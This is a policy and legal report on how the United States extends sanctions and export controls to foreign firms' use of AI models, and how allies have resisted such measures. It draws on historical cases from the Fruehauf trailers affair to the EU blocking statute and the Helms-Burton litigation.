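# Controls on the use of foreign AI models beyond a country's borders, and how allies might resist them

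## Who can forbid a firm abroad to use an AI model

An extraterritorial control is a rule one state imposes on what foreign people or firms do outside its borders. Governments have long used such rules to restrict trade with their adversaries in pipeline parts, oil, bank payments and computer chips. In 2025 and 2026 the United States extended the practice to artificial intelligence, and its allies now have to decide how far to cooperate.

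An AI model is a program trained on large amounts of data to write text or software, read documents or operate other programs. American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, so a firm in Germany or Japan often uses a foreign one. A government can try to influence that choice by withholding its own country's models and the chips that run them, or by penalising foreigners who deal with a rival country's models. The United States has done the first and threatened the second. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers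 worldwide. In July, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the prospect of sanctions on Chinese makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download and run (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026).

Germany and Japan are third countries, meaning that they neither impose the control nor are its target. In a hypothetical example of how a control could affect a company in such a country, a German machine maker uses a Chinese open-weight model to draft manuals and write control software. The model saves it €4 million a year compared with the next best choice. The company also sells machines in the United States, and it would lose €900 million if Washington shut it out of that market. Bessent's threat concerned the makers of models, but this example supposes that Washington also threatens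 their users.

### Five measures that are easy to confuse

Primary sanctions are prohibitions that bind the sanctioning state's own citizens, firms and territory. Under American law, according to Göcke's *The Increasing Extraterritoriality of EU Sanctions Law* (2026), they cover citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone residing in the United States, and companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. They generally do not cover separate foreign subsidiaries, except under the Cuba and Iran programmes. On 19 October 2026, the Treasury's sanctions office sanctioned five Chinese companies, which ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) links to an engineer accused of stealing intellectual property. The entry for one Beijing venture fund, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), freezes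 the fund's property and bans all transactions with it except the import of goods. Lawyers call such a freeze blocking sanctions. An American bank has to turn the fund away, but the ban would not cover a German investor who put in euros through a German bank.

Secondary sanctions close that gap by penalizing foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party, even when the deal has no link to the sanctioning state. Under the Iran Sanctions Act, the American government must impose at least five of twelve listed penalties on a foreign firm that does certain kinds of business with Iran. The list, reprinted in *Secondary Sanctions* (Ruys and Ryngaert, 2020), includes a bar on American bank loans above $10 million a year, a bar on American government contracts, and a ban on entry for the firm's officers. The aim is to prevent what sanctions lawyers call backfilling, in which, for example, German companies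 replace American ones that leave a market, so the target loses very little.

Writers define "secondary" sanctions differently, and the difference matters for the law. Many American writers use the term only for a loss of access to American markets. They would call a fine on a French bank for a dollar payment to Iran a primary sanction, because the dollars passed through New York. Ruys and Ryngaert call the fine secondary, because it really governs trade between France and Iran.

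A re-export control is a licence requirement that still applies to an item after it has left the exporting country. If a Dutch factory builds an American component into a machine and sells the machine to Iran, the sale can need permission from Washington even though no American takes part in it. For most destinations, Göcke explains, the requirement applies once controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the machine's value; for Iran, Cuba, Syria and North Korea, the threshold is 10%. A related American rule, the foreign direct product rule, covers goods made abroad with the help of American technology, even if they contain no American parts.

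All these measures differ from an ordinary import or use ban, which governs what people may bring into a country or run there. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a Chinese model maker, and to remove the ones they have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes its terms, which also cover "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not affect private computers or personal use, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. In a statement carried by Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry objected to the treatment of Chinese suppliers, calling the order discriminatory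 and an abuse of the idea of national security. The order governs only what American agencies buy and run, but it can still influence firms abroad. A German supplier whose software for an American agency was developed with DeepSeek stands to lose the contract, and may stop using DeepSeek altogether rather than maintain two versions of the product.

Finally, a blocking statute forbids firms to obey listed foreign sanctions and may let them recover their losses. (It is unrelated to blocking sanctions.) The European Union has had one since 1996. It lists only American laws about Cuba and Iran, so a German exporter that dropped an Iranian customer to comply with one of those laws could be breaking European law, but the machine maker would not be breaking it by dropping a Chinese AI model.

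### Grounds of jurisdiction

States regulate conduct abroad all the time, and much of that regulation is lawful. Customary international law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it wants to regulate. TLB's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* sets out the accepted kinds of connection, and four of them matter for sanctions:

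- Territory. A state governs what happens inside its borders.
- Nationality. A state may regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere. American bribery law follows American companies overseas on this basis.
- Effects. A state may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home, such as a foreign cartel that raises prices for its consumers.
- Protection of the state. A state may forbid foreigners abroad to act against its security or a few similarly basic interests. Counterfeiting and espionage are the textbook cases.

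Two further grounds for jurisdiction, harm to a state's nationals and crimes of universal concern such as piracy, rarely matter in sanctions law. Several states can have a valid claim over the same conduct, and customary law has no rule for ranking the claims. So even if the United States had a valid claim over a German company, Germany would still have its own, and the company could face contradictory orders that were both lawful.

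Of the four grounds, territory gives the United States no claim over the machine maker, whose servers are in Germany and whose model came from China. Nationality gives it none either, because international law ties a company's nationality to its place of incorporation. The United States has tried to extend this ground to foreign subsidiaries under American control and to American goods after their sale abroad. Ruys and Ryngaert reject both extensions, because a subsidiary incorporated in France is French whoever owns its shares, and a component has no nationality. They do accept that the American claim is stronger where the buyer promised, as a condition of the export licence, not to resell the item to a place like Iran.

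The effects ground comes up mostly in bank cases. A dollar payment between two foreign companies normally clears through a bank in the United States, and American authorities argue that the sender thereby exports a financial service from the United States. A federal judge in New York accepted that argument in 2016. TLB's *New Paper on Currency-Based Jurisdiction in U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* (2026) rejects it because the effect must be substantial, and a payment that begins and ends abroad and merely clears in New York does not disrupt the American financial system. Such a payment does make American sanctions less effective abroad, but the paper does not count that as an effect inside the United States. Christine Abely and Haley Anderson, whose research TLB summarises, examined 127 American enforcement actions from the first Trump administration to the end of the Biden administration. About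 one in five relied on the use of the dollar in some form, and those cases accounted for about 60% of the more than $3 billion in penalties and settlements.

Even this thin link is missing for the machine maker, which downloaded the weights and paid nobody in dollars. One company's €4 million saving is unlikely to count as a substantial effect, though Washington could argue that each foreign user of Chinese models strengthens a rival and takes revenue from American laboratories.

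The remaining ground, protection of the state, is the most flexible, because a government can describe nearly any trade with an adversary as a security threat. But it is usually worded to cover conduct "directed against" the state's security, which does not describe drafting manuals for milling machines. Ruys and Ryngaert doubt that even Iran and Cuba pose the kind of objective threat that would justify penalties on third-country firms. American courts may well be more receptive to the security argument. The judge in the 2016 case remarked that an objection to the reach of the Iran rules would probably fail, because those rules protect the government's right to defend itself.

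So a fine on the machine maker would be hard to defend, but shutting it out of the American market would be easier to defend. Ruys and Ryngaert regard denying access to markets, banks or the country itself as presumptively lawful under the customary rules, because a foreign company has no general right to that access. On this view, the state is withdrawing a privilege on its own territory, even though its reason for doing so lies in Germany. They cite the Arab League's boycott of Israel, which also penalised outsiders who traded with Israel. The United States passed laws to counteract the boycott but never called it a breach of international law.

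Trade treaties, however, may grant the access that customary law does not, and how they apply to secondary sanctions was still largely untested when Ruys and Ryngaert wrote in 2020. In *Secondary Sanctions, Access Restrictions and Customary International Law*, Ruys, Ryngaert and Rodríguez Silvestre (2024) observe that the dispute over lawfulness has since intensified. European institutions have objected more strongly. In *Extraterritorial sanctions on trade and investments and European responses*, a study for the European Parliament, Stoll, Blockmans and colleagues (2020) treat the American measures as a challenge to the sovereignty of the European Union and its members. The objection has lost some force since 2022, because the Union's own sanctions on Russia increasingly cover situations with no genuine link to the Union. Göcke documents this change and considers it incompatible with the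 Union's formal legal position.

The penalty with the strongest legal basis would also cost the machine maker €900 million.

### Where the model runs

Apart from the legal question, a government needs a practical way to enforce a ban on a firm abroad. Its options depend on how the firm uses the model, and three arrangements are common.

A firm that uses a hosted model sends its text to computers that the maker runs or rents. The maker can end the service at any moment, and so can a government with authority over the maker. The US government did this in June 2026, when it gave an instruction to an American company on American soil and users in Germany lost access to the models. It did not need to claim jurisdiction over those users. The US government has no such authority over a Chinese maker and can only put pressure on it indirectly, through its dollar payments and its supply of chips.

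The firm can instead download open weights and run them on rented chips in a cloud company's data centre. It is then vulnerable through the cloud company rather than the model's maker, which need not even know that the firm exists. Primary sanctions bind an American cloud company and its foreign branches, and a European one probably still depends on chips that American export rules cover.

The machine maker uses the remaining arrangement and runs the weights on its own servers. Khawam notes that a developer loses control of weights once it has published them. A copy on a disk in Stuttgart keeps working whatever happens to the company that trained it. The US government can make it harder to get the next version, if the download site is American, and harder to buy more chips. But export rules apply to exports, re-exports and transfers, so they give it much less control over a chip that is already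 installed and only runs a different program.

For an American government that wants a German firm to stop using a Chinese model, the points of contact are these:

| | Hosted by its maker | Open weights, rented cloud | Open weights, own servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payments | Fees to the maker, if they clear in dollars | Rent to the cloud company, if it clears in dollars | None to the maker |
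| Cloud | Any American cloud that the maker rents | The cloud company, if American | None |
| Chips | The maker's supply | The cloud company's supply | The firm's next purchase |
| Downloads | None needed | New versions, if the site is American | New versions, if the site is American |
| Sales | The firm's American sales | The firm's American sales | The firm's American sales |

Only the bottom row is the same throughout, because a firm can avoid every point of contact except its American customers by changing how it runs the model.

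Violations are also hard to detect, because nobody outside a company can easily see which model drafted a manual. The DeepSeek order has the same problem, and Udinmwen's report in TechRadar describes third-party products as a major challenge to track. A firm like the machine maker therefore faces a low chance of punishment, though even a low chance may be enough to deter it.

### When it pays to obey

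Suppose the machine maker's board cares only about money and takes a gamble at its average value. If it keeps the model, it keeps the value of the forbidden dealing, B, and runs a chance p of a foreign punishment that would cost L. If it drops the model, it gives up B. Where a blocking statute applies, it also runs a chance q of a fine F at home for having obeyed a foreign order. Keeping the model is therefore worth B − p × L, and dropping it is worth −q × F. The board should obey when

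p × L > B + q × F

The left side is the expected cost of disobeying, and the right side is the expected cost of obeying. All amounts cover one year. A longer ban from the American market would make L larger.

If the chance of punishment is 2%, the expected loss from defiance is 2% of €900 million, or €18 million. Using the model saves only €4 million, so the company obeys if it faces no fine at home for doing so. Obeying would remain the better choice at any chance of punishment above about 0.44%, or one in 225. Washington therefore needs to do little enforcement as long as the company's board believes the chance is higher than that.

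Now suppose that Germany adds a fine for obeying, with a 5% chance that the authorities actually impose it. To change the company's decision, the right side has to rise from €4 million to more than €18 million, so the expected fine must exceed €14 million. At a 5% chance, that takes a fine of more than €280 million, a very large penalty for changing software suppliers. If the authorities punished half of all cases, a fine of just over €28 million would be enough. But if Washington doubled its own chance of punishment to 4%, the fine needed at Germany's original 5% would rise to more than €640 million.

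A rival with only €100 million to lose in the United States would decide differently under the same threat. Its expected loss is €2 million, less than the €4 million it saves by using the Chinese model, so it ignores the US threat. The decision depends just as much on B, the advantage of the Chinese model over the next best one, which is small where a decent substitute exists. If there were no substitute and the machine maker stood to lose €30 million a year without the model, it would refuse to obey even with €900 million at stake.

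The rule leaves out a lot, including reputation, which could push a firm either way. German customers may dislike a supplier that takes instructions from Washington, while American customers may dislike one known for Chinese software.

The managers who make the decision also face personal risks. An individual who wilfully violates the main American sanctions statute can be sentenced to up to 20 years in prison. Ruys and Ryngaert think the statute's wording could be read to cover foreigners with no link to the United States, although prosecutors have so far always relied on some link. The United States can also bar managers from entering the country. In February 2020 the Spanish hotel group Meliá announced that its chief executive had been refused entry over the group's business in Cuba. A manager who can no longer visit the American subsidiary gets very little of the €4 million, which goes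 to the shareholders.

A real board would not know that its chance of punishment was 2%. American sanctions law uses open-ended phrases such as "significant goods or services", and a company cannot look up how much is significant. A board that believes the chance is between 0.1% and 10% may well plan for 10%, which means an expected loss of €90 million. The result is usually overcompliance, where firms give up lawful business because a sanctions penalty might follow. A compliance officer at a large European bank told Ruys and Ryngaert about it.

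Banks may settle the matter before the company's board does. Göcke notes that many companies outside the United States, especially banks, are unwilling to keep dealing with a partner on the main American blacklist. A bank can apply the same rule with its own numbers. Its B is the profit it makes on one machine maker, and its L is its access to dollars, without which it could not serve most of its other large clients. The bank will therefore obey at a much lower chance of punishment than the machine maker would, and it can make the company's next loan conditional on giving up the model.

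## The Soviet pipeline and the Cuba laws, 1965 to 2007

A company choosing between obeying an American order and keeping a profitable contract also has to consider what its own government and courts will do. During and after the Cold War, allied governments and courts intervened several times when Washington tried to stop companies abroad from trading with China, the Soviet Union and Cuba. Many of these companies were subsidiaries of American ones, so Washington could at least put pressure on their owners.

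### Trailers for China

From December 1950 the United States banned all trade with China, including trade by foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. Corcoran, in *The Trading with the Enemy Act*, thought Canada had probably felt this more than any other country, because so many Canadian companies had American owners. Canada allowed trade with China in everything except strategic goods, yet the American rules blocked a sale of 1,000 motor vehicles. As far as Corcoran could tell, Washington put pressure on the American shareholders, who then instructed the foreign subsidiary, and never acted against a subsidiary directly.

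A French court broke that chain of command. The truck maker Berliet planned to export trailers and other equipment to China and had ordered them from Fruehauf-France, which was mostly owned by the Fruehauf group of Detroit. When American authorities began to investigate, the parent group told Fruehauf-France to cancel. Berliet refused to release it from the contract and threatened to sue. According to Quimbee's summary of *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Berliet accounted for 40% of the subsidiary's exports. Cancelling would have exposed Fruehauf-France to damages of more than five million francs, and if the company had collapsed, over 600 people would have lost their jobs.

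Raoul Massardy, the French general manager, resigned, and he and the other French directors took the dispute to the commercial court. The American directors replied that a court could not interfere in a company's management on behalf of a minority. The court appointed a temporary administrator to run Fruehauf-France and carry out the contract, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment in May 1965. The judges put the company's survival above the wishes of its majority owners, without having to decide whether the American embargo was lawful. The US Treasury then dropped the matter, reasoning that Americans no longer controlled the company.

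The solution suited almost everyone, because Berliet got its trailers and the parent company could tell the US government that it had given the required order but a French court had overridden it.

Washington relaxed its embargo on China in December 1969 because it wanted better relations. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies could now sell to China if they avoided dollar accounts, strategic goods and goods of American origin. Corcoran pointed out that Washington had licensed this trade without giving up its claim of jurisdiction, and that the new rule did not define American origin. A Canadian mill that used American chemicals to make newsprint might therefore still have needed permission to sell it to China.

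### Compressors for Siberia

By 1981 Western European companies had contracts to supply compressors and turbines for a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. That December the Polish government declared martial law to suppress the trade union Solidarity. President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible, and on 30 December he placed equipment for transporting oil and gas under export control. Exporters now needed a licence, which the Commerce Department was not issuing. *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (Cogswell 1984) gives the example of a European gas turbine with rotors and blades from the American company General Electric, which its maker could no longer send to the Soviet Union. The United States had used such re-export controls fairly often.

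The measures of 18 June 1982 went much further. They followed a summit at Versailles, after which President Mitterrand said that its joint declaration on trade with the East would not change French credit policy towards the Soviet Union. Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, even for goods with no American content, and to foreign companies that built equipment with technology licensed from an American firm. The extension to licensed technology was an early control similar to the foreign direct product rule. The ban applied to existing contracts, so a company that obeyed would owe damages to its Soviet customer.

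Britain already had a law it could use, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Parliament had passed after American antitrust cases against an alleged international uranium cartel. The Act lets a minister forbid people doing business in Britain from complying with foreign measures that damage British trade, or from handing over evidence that foreign authorities demand. American courts can award several times the actual loss in antitrust cases, and the Act lets a British defendant who has paid such an award sue in Britain to recover the excess. In summer 1982, the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, made an order under the Act against the American re-export rules. He then directed four companies, including the turbine maker John Brown, not to obey them.

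Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, had built compressors for the pipeline. The French government requisitioned them and ordered the subsidiary to deliver them. West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts but issued no comparable orders. The main Italian supplier, Nuovo Pignone, belonged to a state-owned group.

The European Community (1982) set out the legal objections in a note of 12 August. Its main points were that a company's nationality follows its place of incorporation and that goods and technology have no nationality. Ruys and Ryngaert later made the same points, but the Community was stricter than they are about contracts in which European licensees promised to follow American export rules. It considered such clauses a misuse of private contracts to evade the limits of international law.

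Washington could hardly claim jurisdiction on the most flexible ground, protection of the state, because Reagan had imposed the controls under the foreign policy section of American law rather than the separate section for national security. The note also said that American law forbade American companies to join foreign boycotts of friendly countries, and Washington was now demanding something close to that from European companies.

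Washington's lawyers argued that control of a company mattered more than where it was incorporated. Appleton (1984), in *Dresser Industries*, describes their best evidence, a statement by the president of the Dresser group's compressor business, who had the authority to tell Dresser France whether to obey the French requisition and had chosen to disregard the American controls. The lawyers also argued that licensing a technology does not transfer ownership of it, so American jurisdiction lasts as long as the licence. But the US Supreme Court had ruled that same June that a Japanese-owned company incorporated in New York was American and had to follow American employment law. The Europeans were using the same test of nationality.

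The issue also came before a Dutch court. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, to a French company for use in the Soviet Union. It then declined to deliver because of the American rules, and the buyer sued. On 17 September the court ordered Sensor to deliver, in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982). It found that none of the nationality, protective and effects grounds for jurisdiction supported the American embargo. Appleton reads the judgment as allowing the protective ground to cover American subsidiaries abroad only if the national security or creditworthiness of the United States were at stake.

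Sensor had been willing to obey Washington until a customer took it to court. Other companies delivered, and the Commerce Department punished them by cutting off their access to American exports. Appleton lists six such orders from 1982:

| Company | Country | Shipment | Date of US order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dresser France | France | Three compressors | 26 August |
| Creusot-Loire | France | Its part in the Dresser shipment | 26 August |
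| Nuovo Pignone | Italy | Two turbines with General Electric rotors | 4 September |
| John Brown | Britain | Six turbines with General Electric rotors | 9 September |
| AEG-Kanis | West Germany | Two turbines with rotors made under General Electric licence | 5 October |
| Mannesmann | West Germany | The same two turbines | 5 October |

The department asked for the first order two hours after the ship carrying Dresser's compressors sailed. The order barred Dresser France from all goods and technology exported from the United States, but twelve days later the department narrowed it to those for oil and gas. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban* described the change as Reagan's move to prevent a serious breach with the allies.

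The decision rule for the German machine maker helps explain why such punishments did not stop deliveries. For Dresser France, the chance of punishment, p, was close to 100%, but the loss, L, was limited. The company said it already had all the American technology it needed for the Soviet contract and did not need to buy American goods to fulfill it. If so, the order could hurt its later business but could not stop this sale. Refusing to deliver would have put a contract for 21 compressors at risk and, according to Dresser's lawyers, exposed its employees to civil and criminal penalties under French law. John Brown and Nuovo Pignone built their turbines with American rotors that must already have been in Europe, and Washington could not recall those, just as it could not recall a downloaded AI model.

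Dresser asked a federal court in Washington to suspend the order. The court refused twice without ruling on whether American law applied to a French company. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, before anyone could bring the question back to the court.

### Why Reagan lifted the sanctions

Reagan's own explanation, in the radio address published by the Reagan Library (1982), was that the sanctions were no longer necessary because the allies had agreed on "stronger and more effective measures." He had given the same reason privately four days earlier in *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1982), so he probably believed it. Under the agreement, the allies would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources of energy. They would also tighten controls on strategic goods and try to align their export credit policies.

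A reporter asked Reagan whether he had "caved in" to the Europeans, who "gave up pretty much nothing", and Reagan denied it (Reagan Library, 1982). President Mitterrand then said that France had no part in the reported accord, and NZPA-Reuter's *France remains apart from gasline accord* reported that senior French officials said the allies had reached no agreement.

The agreement and the sanctions were more closely connected than Reagan admitted. Reagan (1982) told the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that lifting the sanctions was a "separate decision". But according to minutes of a National Security Council meeting that month, published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, the Secretary of State, George Shultz, told colleagues that final allied approval depended on changes to the American sanctions. Shultz also said that the common ground they had found let the allies feel they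 had not negotiated under duress. So the allies could wait for Reagan to move on the sanctions before they signed, and Reagan could present the result as a success for the alliance. This explains the timing and form of the retreat, but not why Reagan, who had extended the sanctions in June, wanted to end them by November.

The cost to American business is one possible reason Reagan lifted the sanctions. Caterpillar had lost a $90 million order for pipelaying machines to Komatsu of Japan. Appleton cites an estimate that a successful embargo would have cost American industry between $300 million and $800 million in exports, and foreign subsidiaries and licensees up to $1.6 billion. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that the head of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote to the White House on 14 July to object that the controls were unilateral, extraterritorial and retroactive. Yet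 Reagan kept the sanctions for four more months and added penalties on European companies during that time. He also faced pressure to keep them. In August the Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) praised the tough line and argued that the Soviet economy was extremely vulnerable to Western sanctions.

A better explanation is that the sanctions had already failed. European companies had shipped compressors and turbines, and each delivery reduced what the embargo could achieve. Even a complete ban would probably have delayed the pipeline by months rather than years. The Soviet Union made 10 to 16 megawatt compressors, smaller than the 25 megawatt Western ones, but it could run them in clusters or take them from its domestic pipelines. It had also overcome an earlier embargo. Appleton recounts that it made no 40-inch steel pipe in 1961, lost its Western supply of large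 pipe in 1962 and 1963, and was making 600,000 tons a year by 1965.

The embargo's failure depended on the Europeans acting together. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy all backed the contracts, and Britain used its new Act even though Thatcher was Reagan's closest ally. Appleton found that no member of the alliance supported the embargo. If France alone had resisted, Washington could have isolated one government and a few companies.

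The formal orders mattered less to European-owned companies. The German companies and Nuovo Pignone delivered without one. The contrast between Dresser France and Sensor suggests that orders mattered more to American-owned companies. Dresser France delivered after the requisition and could then argue in an American court that its own government had compelled it. The US government's lawyers replied that the company had encouraged France to issue the order. Even if it had, the order gave a company that wanted to deliver a legal reason to do so.

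The business costs had more influence on Congress afterwards. A House committee estimated the loss from the pipeline controls at more than $850 million in exports and at least 25,000 jobs, and complained that foreign customers no longer trusted American suppliers. It proposed requiring a new law before the president could apply foreign policy controls abroad. The Senate was less accommodating. The Act that Congress passed in 1985 gave existing contracts considerable protection but left the wider claim of jurisdiction in place. Appleton concluded that if Washington wanted such controls to work, it should threaten American parent companies with heavier penalties.

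### The laws of 1996

In 1992 Congress again targeted foreign companies, barring foreign subsidiaries of American companies from trading with Cuba. In February 1996 Cuban fighters shot down two small planes belonging to a Cuban exile group, and the following month President Clinton signed the Helms-Burton Act. Under Title III, Americans whose property Cuba has confiscated can sue anyone who "traffics" in it, potentially for three times the value of their claim. A president can suspend the right to sue for six months at a time. Title IV bars executives of companies that traffic in confiscated property, and their spouses and minor children, from entering the United States.

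In August Congress added the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act. A foreign company that invested $40 million or more within a year in an oil or gas project in either country faced at least two penalties from a list that Congress has since extended to twelve.

These laws could reach foreign companies that had no American owners and used no American parts. A Spanish hotel group with no American shareholders could lose a lawsuit in Miami over beachfront land in Cuba. Canada's Sherritt mined nickel at a site that an American company claimed, and the United States barred several of its executives and their families from entering the country. Sherritt stayed in Cuba, where it had far more business than in the United States. Italy's STET, which had invested in the Cuban telephone system, instead paid the American company ITT about $25 million in 1997 to settle ITT's claim.

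The European Community had asked for talks at the World Trade Organization in May 1996, before the Iran and Libya law was enacted. When the talks failed, the WTO set up a panel. The United States argued that the dispute concerned national security and that the WTO had no authority to judge it. A full hearing would have been awkward for both sides. If the panel had accepted the American argument, any member could have used it to excuse almost any trade barrier. If the panel had rejected it, Congress might well have refused to comply and turned against the WTO, which was less than two years old.

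### How the European blocking statute works

On 22 November 1996 the European Union adopted Regulation 2271/96, its blocking statute. An annex named the American laws on Cuba, Iran and Libya that it was meant to counter. In 2018 the Union revived it by adding the renewed American sanctions on Iran, and EUbusiness' *Updated Blocking Statute in support of Iran nuclear deal* (2018) reproduces the European Commission's explanation of its main rules:

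- **Reporting (Article 2).** A European company must tell the Commission within 30 days of learning that a listed law affects its economic or financial interests.
- **Foreign judgments (Article 4).** No court or authority in the Union may recognise or enforce a foreign ruling based on a listed law.
- **Ban on compliance (Article 5).** Europeans may not obey a listed law, whether directly, through a subsidiary or by deliberately failing to act.
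- **Permission to comply (Article 5).** The Commission can make an exception if disobeying the foreign law would seriously damage the company's interests or those of the Union.
- **Recovery of damages (Article 6).** A European company can sue whoever caused its losses by applying a listed law. The court can seize and sell that person's assets.
- **Penalties (Article 9).** Each member state sets and enforces its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

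Suppose a Spanish group runs a hotel in Cuba on land that once belonged to an American family. The family values its claim at $10 million, sues in Miami and wins $30 million. The group has to report the case to the Commission. Spanish courts must refuse to collect the $30 million for the family, and the group may not close the hotel to comply with the American law. The group can also sue the family in Spain to recover its losses, but that claim is worth little unless the family owns something in Europe. If the group owns a hotel in Florida, the family can still collect there.

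Lieberknecht (2018) explains in *The renaissance of the Blocking Statute* that the recovery rule also does not cover the most common loss, a penalty imposed by the American government, because states are immune from such suits. Companies can use the rule only against private parties. For example, a bank that pulls out of a project because of a listed law might have to compensate the other companies in the project, even those with which it has no contract. The rule therefore helps enforce the ban on compliance, but does little for a company that has obeyed the ban and paid an American penalty.

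Penalties under Article 9 vary by country and can be unlimited in some. Even so, a company with a lot to lose in the United States may prefer to pay the European fine. Executives can also look for a commercial excuse to leave, and Lieberknecht expects them to welcome one. The ban covers a company that leaves because of an American law, but that motive is hard to prove if the company's board minutes mention only falling profits.

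### Canada and Mexico

Canada's version is the Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act of 1985, which lets the attorney general forbid companies to comply with foreign measures that harm Canadian trade. A 1992 order forbade compliance with American restrictions on trade between Canada and Cuba and required companies to report any instructions they received about those restrictions. Amendments in force from January 1997 made Helms-Burton judgments unenforceable in Canada and let Canadians who lost such cases sue in Canadian courts to recover what they had to pay. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for a company to C$1.5 million.

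The Canadian order was aimed mainly at subsidiaries of American companies. Under the order, Canadian law could forbid a subsidiary to follow an instruction from its head office. Fruehauf-France had needed a court ruling to establish this in 1965.

Mexico passed its own law in October 1996. It does not list particular foreign laws, so it can cover new ones without amendment. It forbids people and companies in Mexico to take part in acts that harm trade or investment when those acts result from foreign laws applied in Mexico in violation of international law. They must report such cases and may not give information to foreign courts that apply those laws. Mexican courts must refuse to enforce the resulting judgments, and companies can sue to recover their losses. Mexico has used the law at least once, to fine an American-owned Sheraton hotel in Mexico City that expelled a Cuban delegation in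 2006 on instructions that originated with the US Treasury.

### The deals of 1997 and 1998

The dispute over the 1996 laws ended in a political bargain. On 11 April 1997 the European Union agreed to suspend its WTO case. Clinton had already suspended Title III twice, and the Americans said they expected to keep doing so. They also promised to ask Congress for authority to waive the travel bans of Title IV. The two sides would negotiate common rules to discourage investment in illegally confiscated property.

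Later that year, the French oil company Total and its Russian and Malaysian partners tested the truce by signing a $2 billion contract to develop an Iranian gas field, an investment far above the threshold in the American law. At a summit in London on 18 May 1998, the United States waived the penalties for all three companies and indicated that it would do the same for similar European investments. The European Union agreed to the rules on confiscated property and to closer cooperation against terrorism and the spread of weapons.

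Congress never granted the waiver authority for Title IV, so the rules on confiscated property did not take effect. The rest of the deal held well. Clinton and his two successors renewed the suspension of Title III every six months, and the United States penalized no foreign company under the Iran law before 2010.

### Pyjamas and bank accounts

Hardly any governments enforced their blocking laws during these years. The two best-known cases both concerned Cuba and companies with American owners.

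In early 1997 Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary removed Cuban-made pyjamas from its shops after its parent company grew concerned about American law. The Canadian government began investigating whether this broke the 1992 order. About two weeks later Wal-Mart Canada put the pyjamas back on sale, against its parent's wishes. Canada did not prosecute. The US Treasury looked into the matter but imposed no penalty large enough to deter a company of that size.

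The Austrian case began in April 2007, when the bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cuban customers. The American investment firm Cerberus was buying the bank, which would make BAWAG a subsidiary subject to the American rules on Cuba. The customers complained publicly, and the Austrian foreign minister, Ursula Plassnik, replied that Austria was not the 51st American state. The government opened proceedings under its law penalizing breaches of the European statute. BAWAG and Cerberus then obtained an exemption from Washington and offered the customers their accounts back. Austria dropped the case in June.

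BAWAG escaped its conflicting obligations only because the Treasury issued a licence. The Austrian proceedings gave the bank a good reason to request one and Washington a reason to grant it, since refusing would have meant a public quarrel with an ally over about a hundred bank accounts. The statute helped extract a concession, but it is much less clear that it would have protected BAWAG if Washington had refused.

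Compliance was also easy to see in both cases, since pyjamas disappeared from shops and a bank told its customers why it was closing their accounts. The stakes were small as well. Stoll and colleagues reviewed European business losses and found scattered evidence of losses from the Cuban sanctions, but large effects on individual companies from the Iranian ones.

### What restrained Title III

Lieberknecht argues that the European statute and the trade complaints together gave Europe enough leverage to produce the compromise with Clinton. It is hard to give the statute most of the credit, because Clinton first suspended the right to sue in July 1996, four months before the statute existed, though European governments were already threatening countermeasures. The Union also offered something on Cuba itself by adopting a common position in December 1996 that tied closer relations with Havana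 to democracy and human rights. Clinton cited allied efforts of this kind when he renewed the suspension in January 1997. The WTO case then gave both sides a reason to settle before the panel could rule.

The statute was still in force in 2019 and listed more American laws than before. The Union protested and threatened to revive its WTO case. Trump let the suspension of Title III lapse anyway, and from May of that year Americans could bring claims. If the statute had kept Title III inactive before, it should have done so again in 2019. The president had changed, and Trump was less interested in the bargain that Clinton had made.

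One of the first lawsuits came from Havana Docks, an American company that had built piers in Havana and lost them to the Cuban government in 1960. It sued the cruise lines Carnival, Norwegian, Royal Caribbean and the Swiss-based MSC for using the piers. The Miami Herald reported that a federal judge in Miami ordered the four companies to pay $439 million, but an appeals court reversed the ruling. On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Havana Docks. The company's right to operate the piers would have expired in 2004, long before the cruise ships arrived, but according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rules Against Cruise Lines in Cuba Dispute* (2026), the justices held that docking at the confiscated piers was enough.

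Steptoe's *A New Era for Cuba Claims* (2026) describes this as the Supreme Court's first interpretation of the Act's text. The broad reading makes Title III more dangerous for foreign companies with assets in the United States. The blocking statute still prevents European courts from enforcing Title III judgments, but it doesn't protect those assets.

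## Iran: bank penalties and Europe's blocking statute, 2010 to 2025

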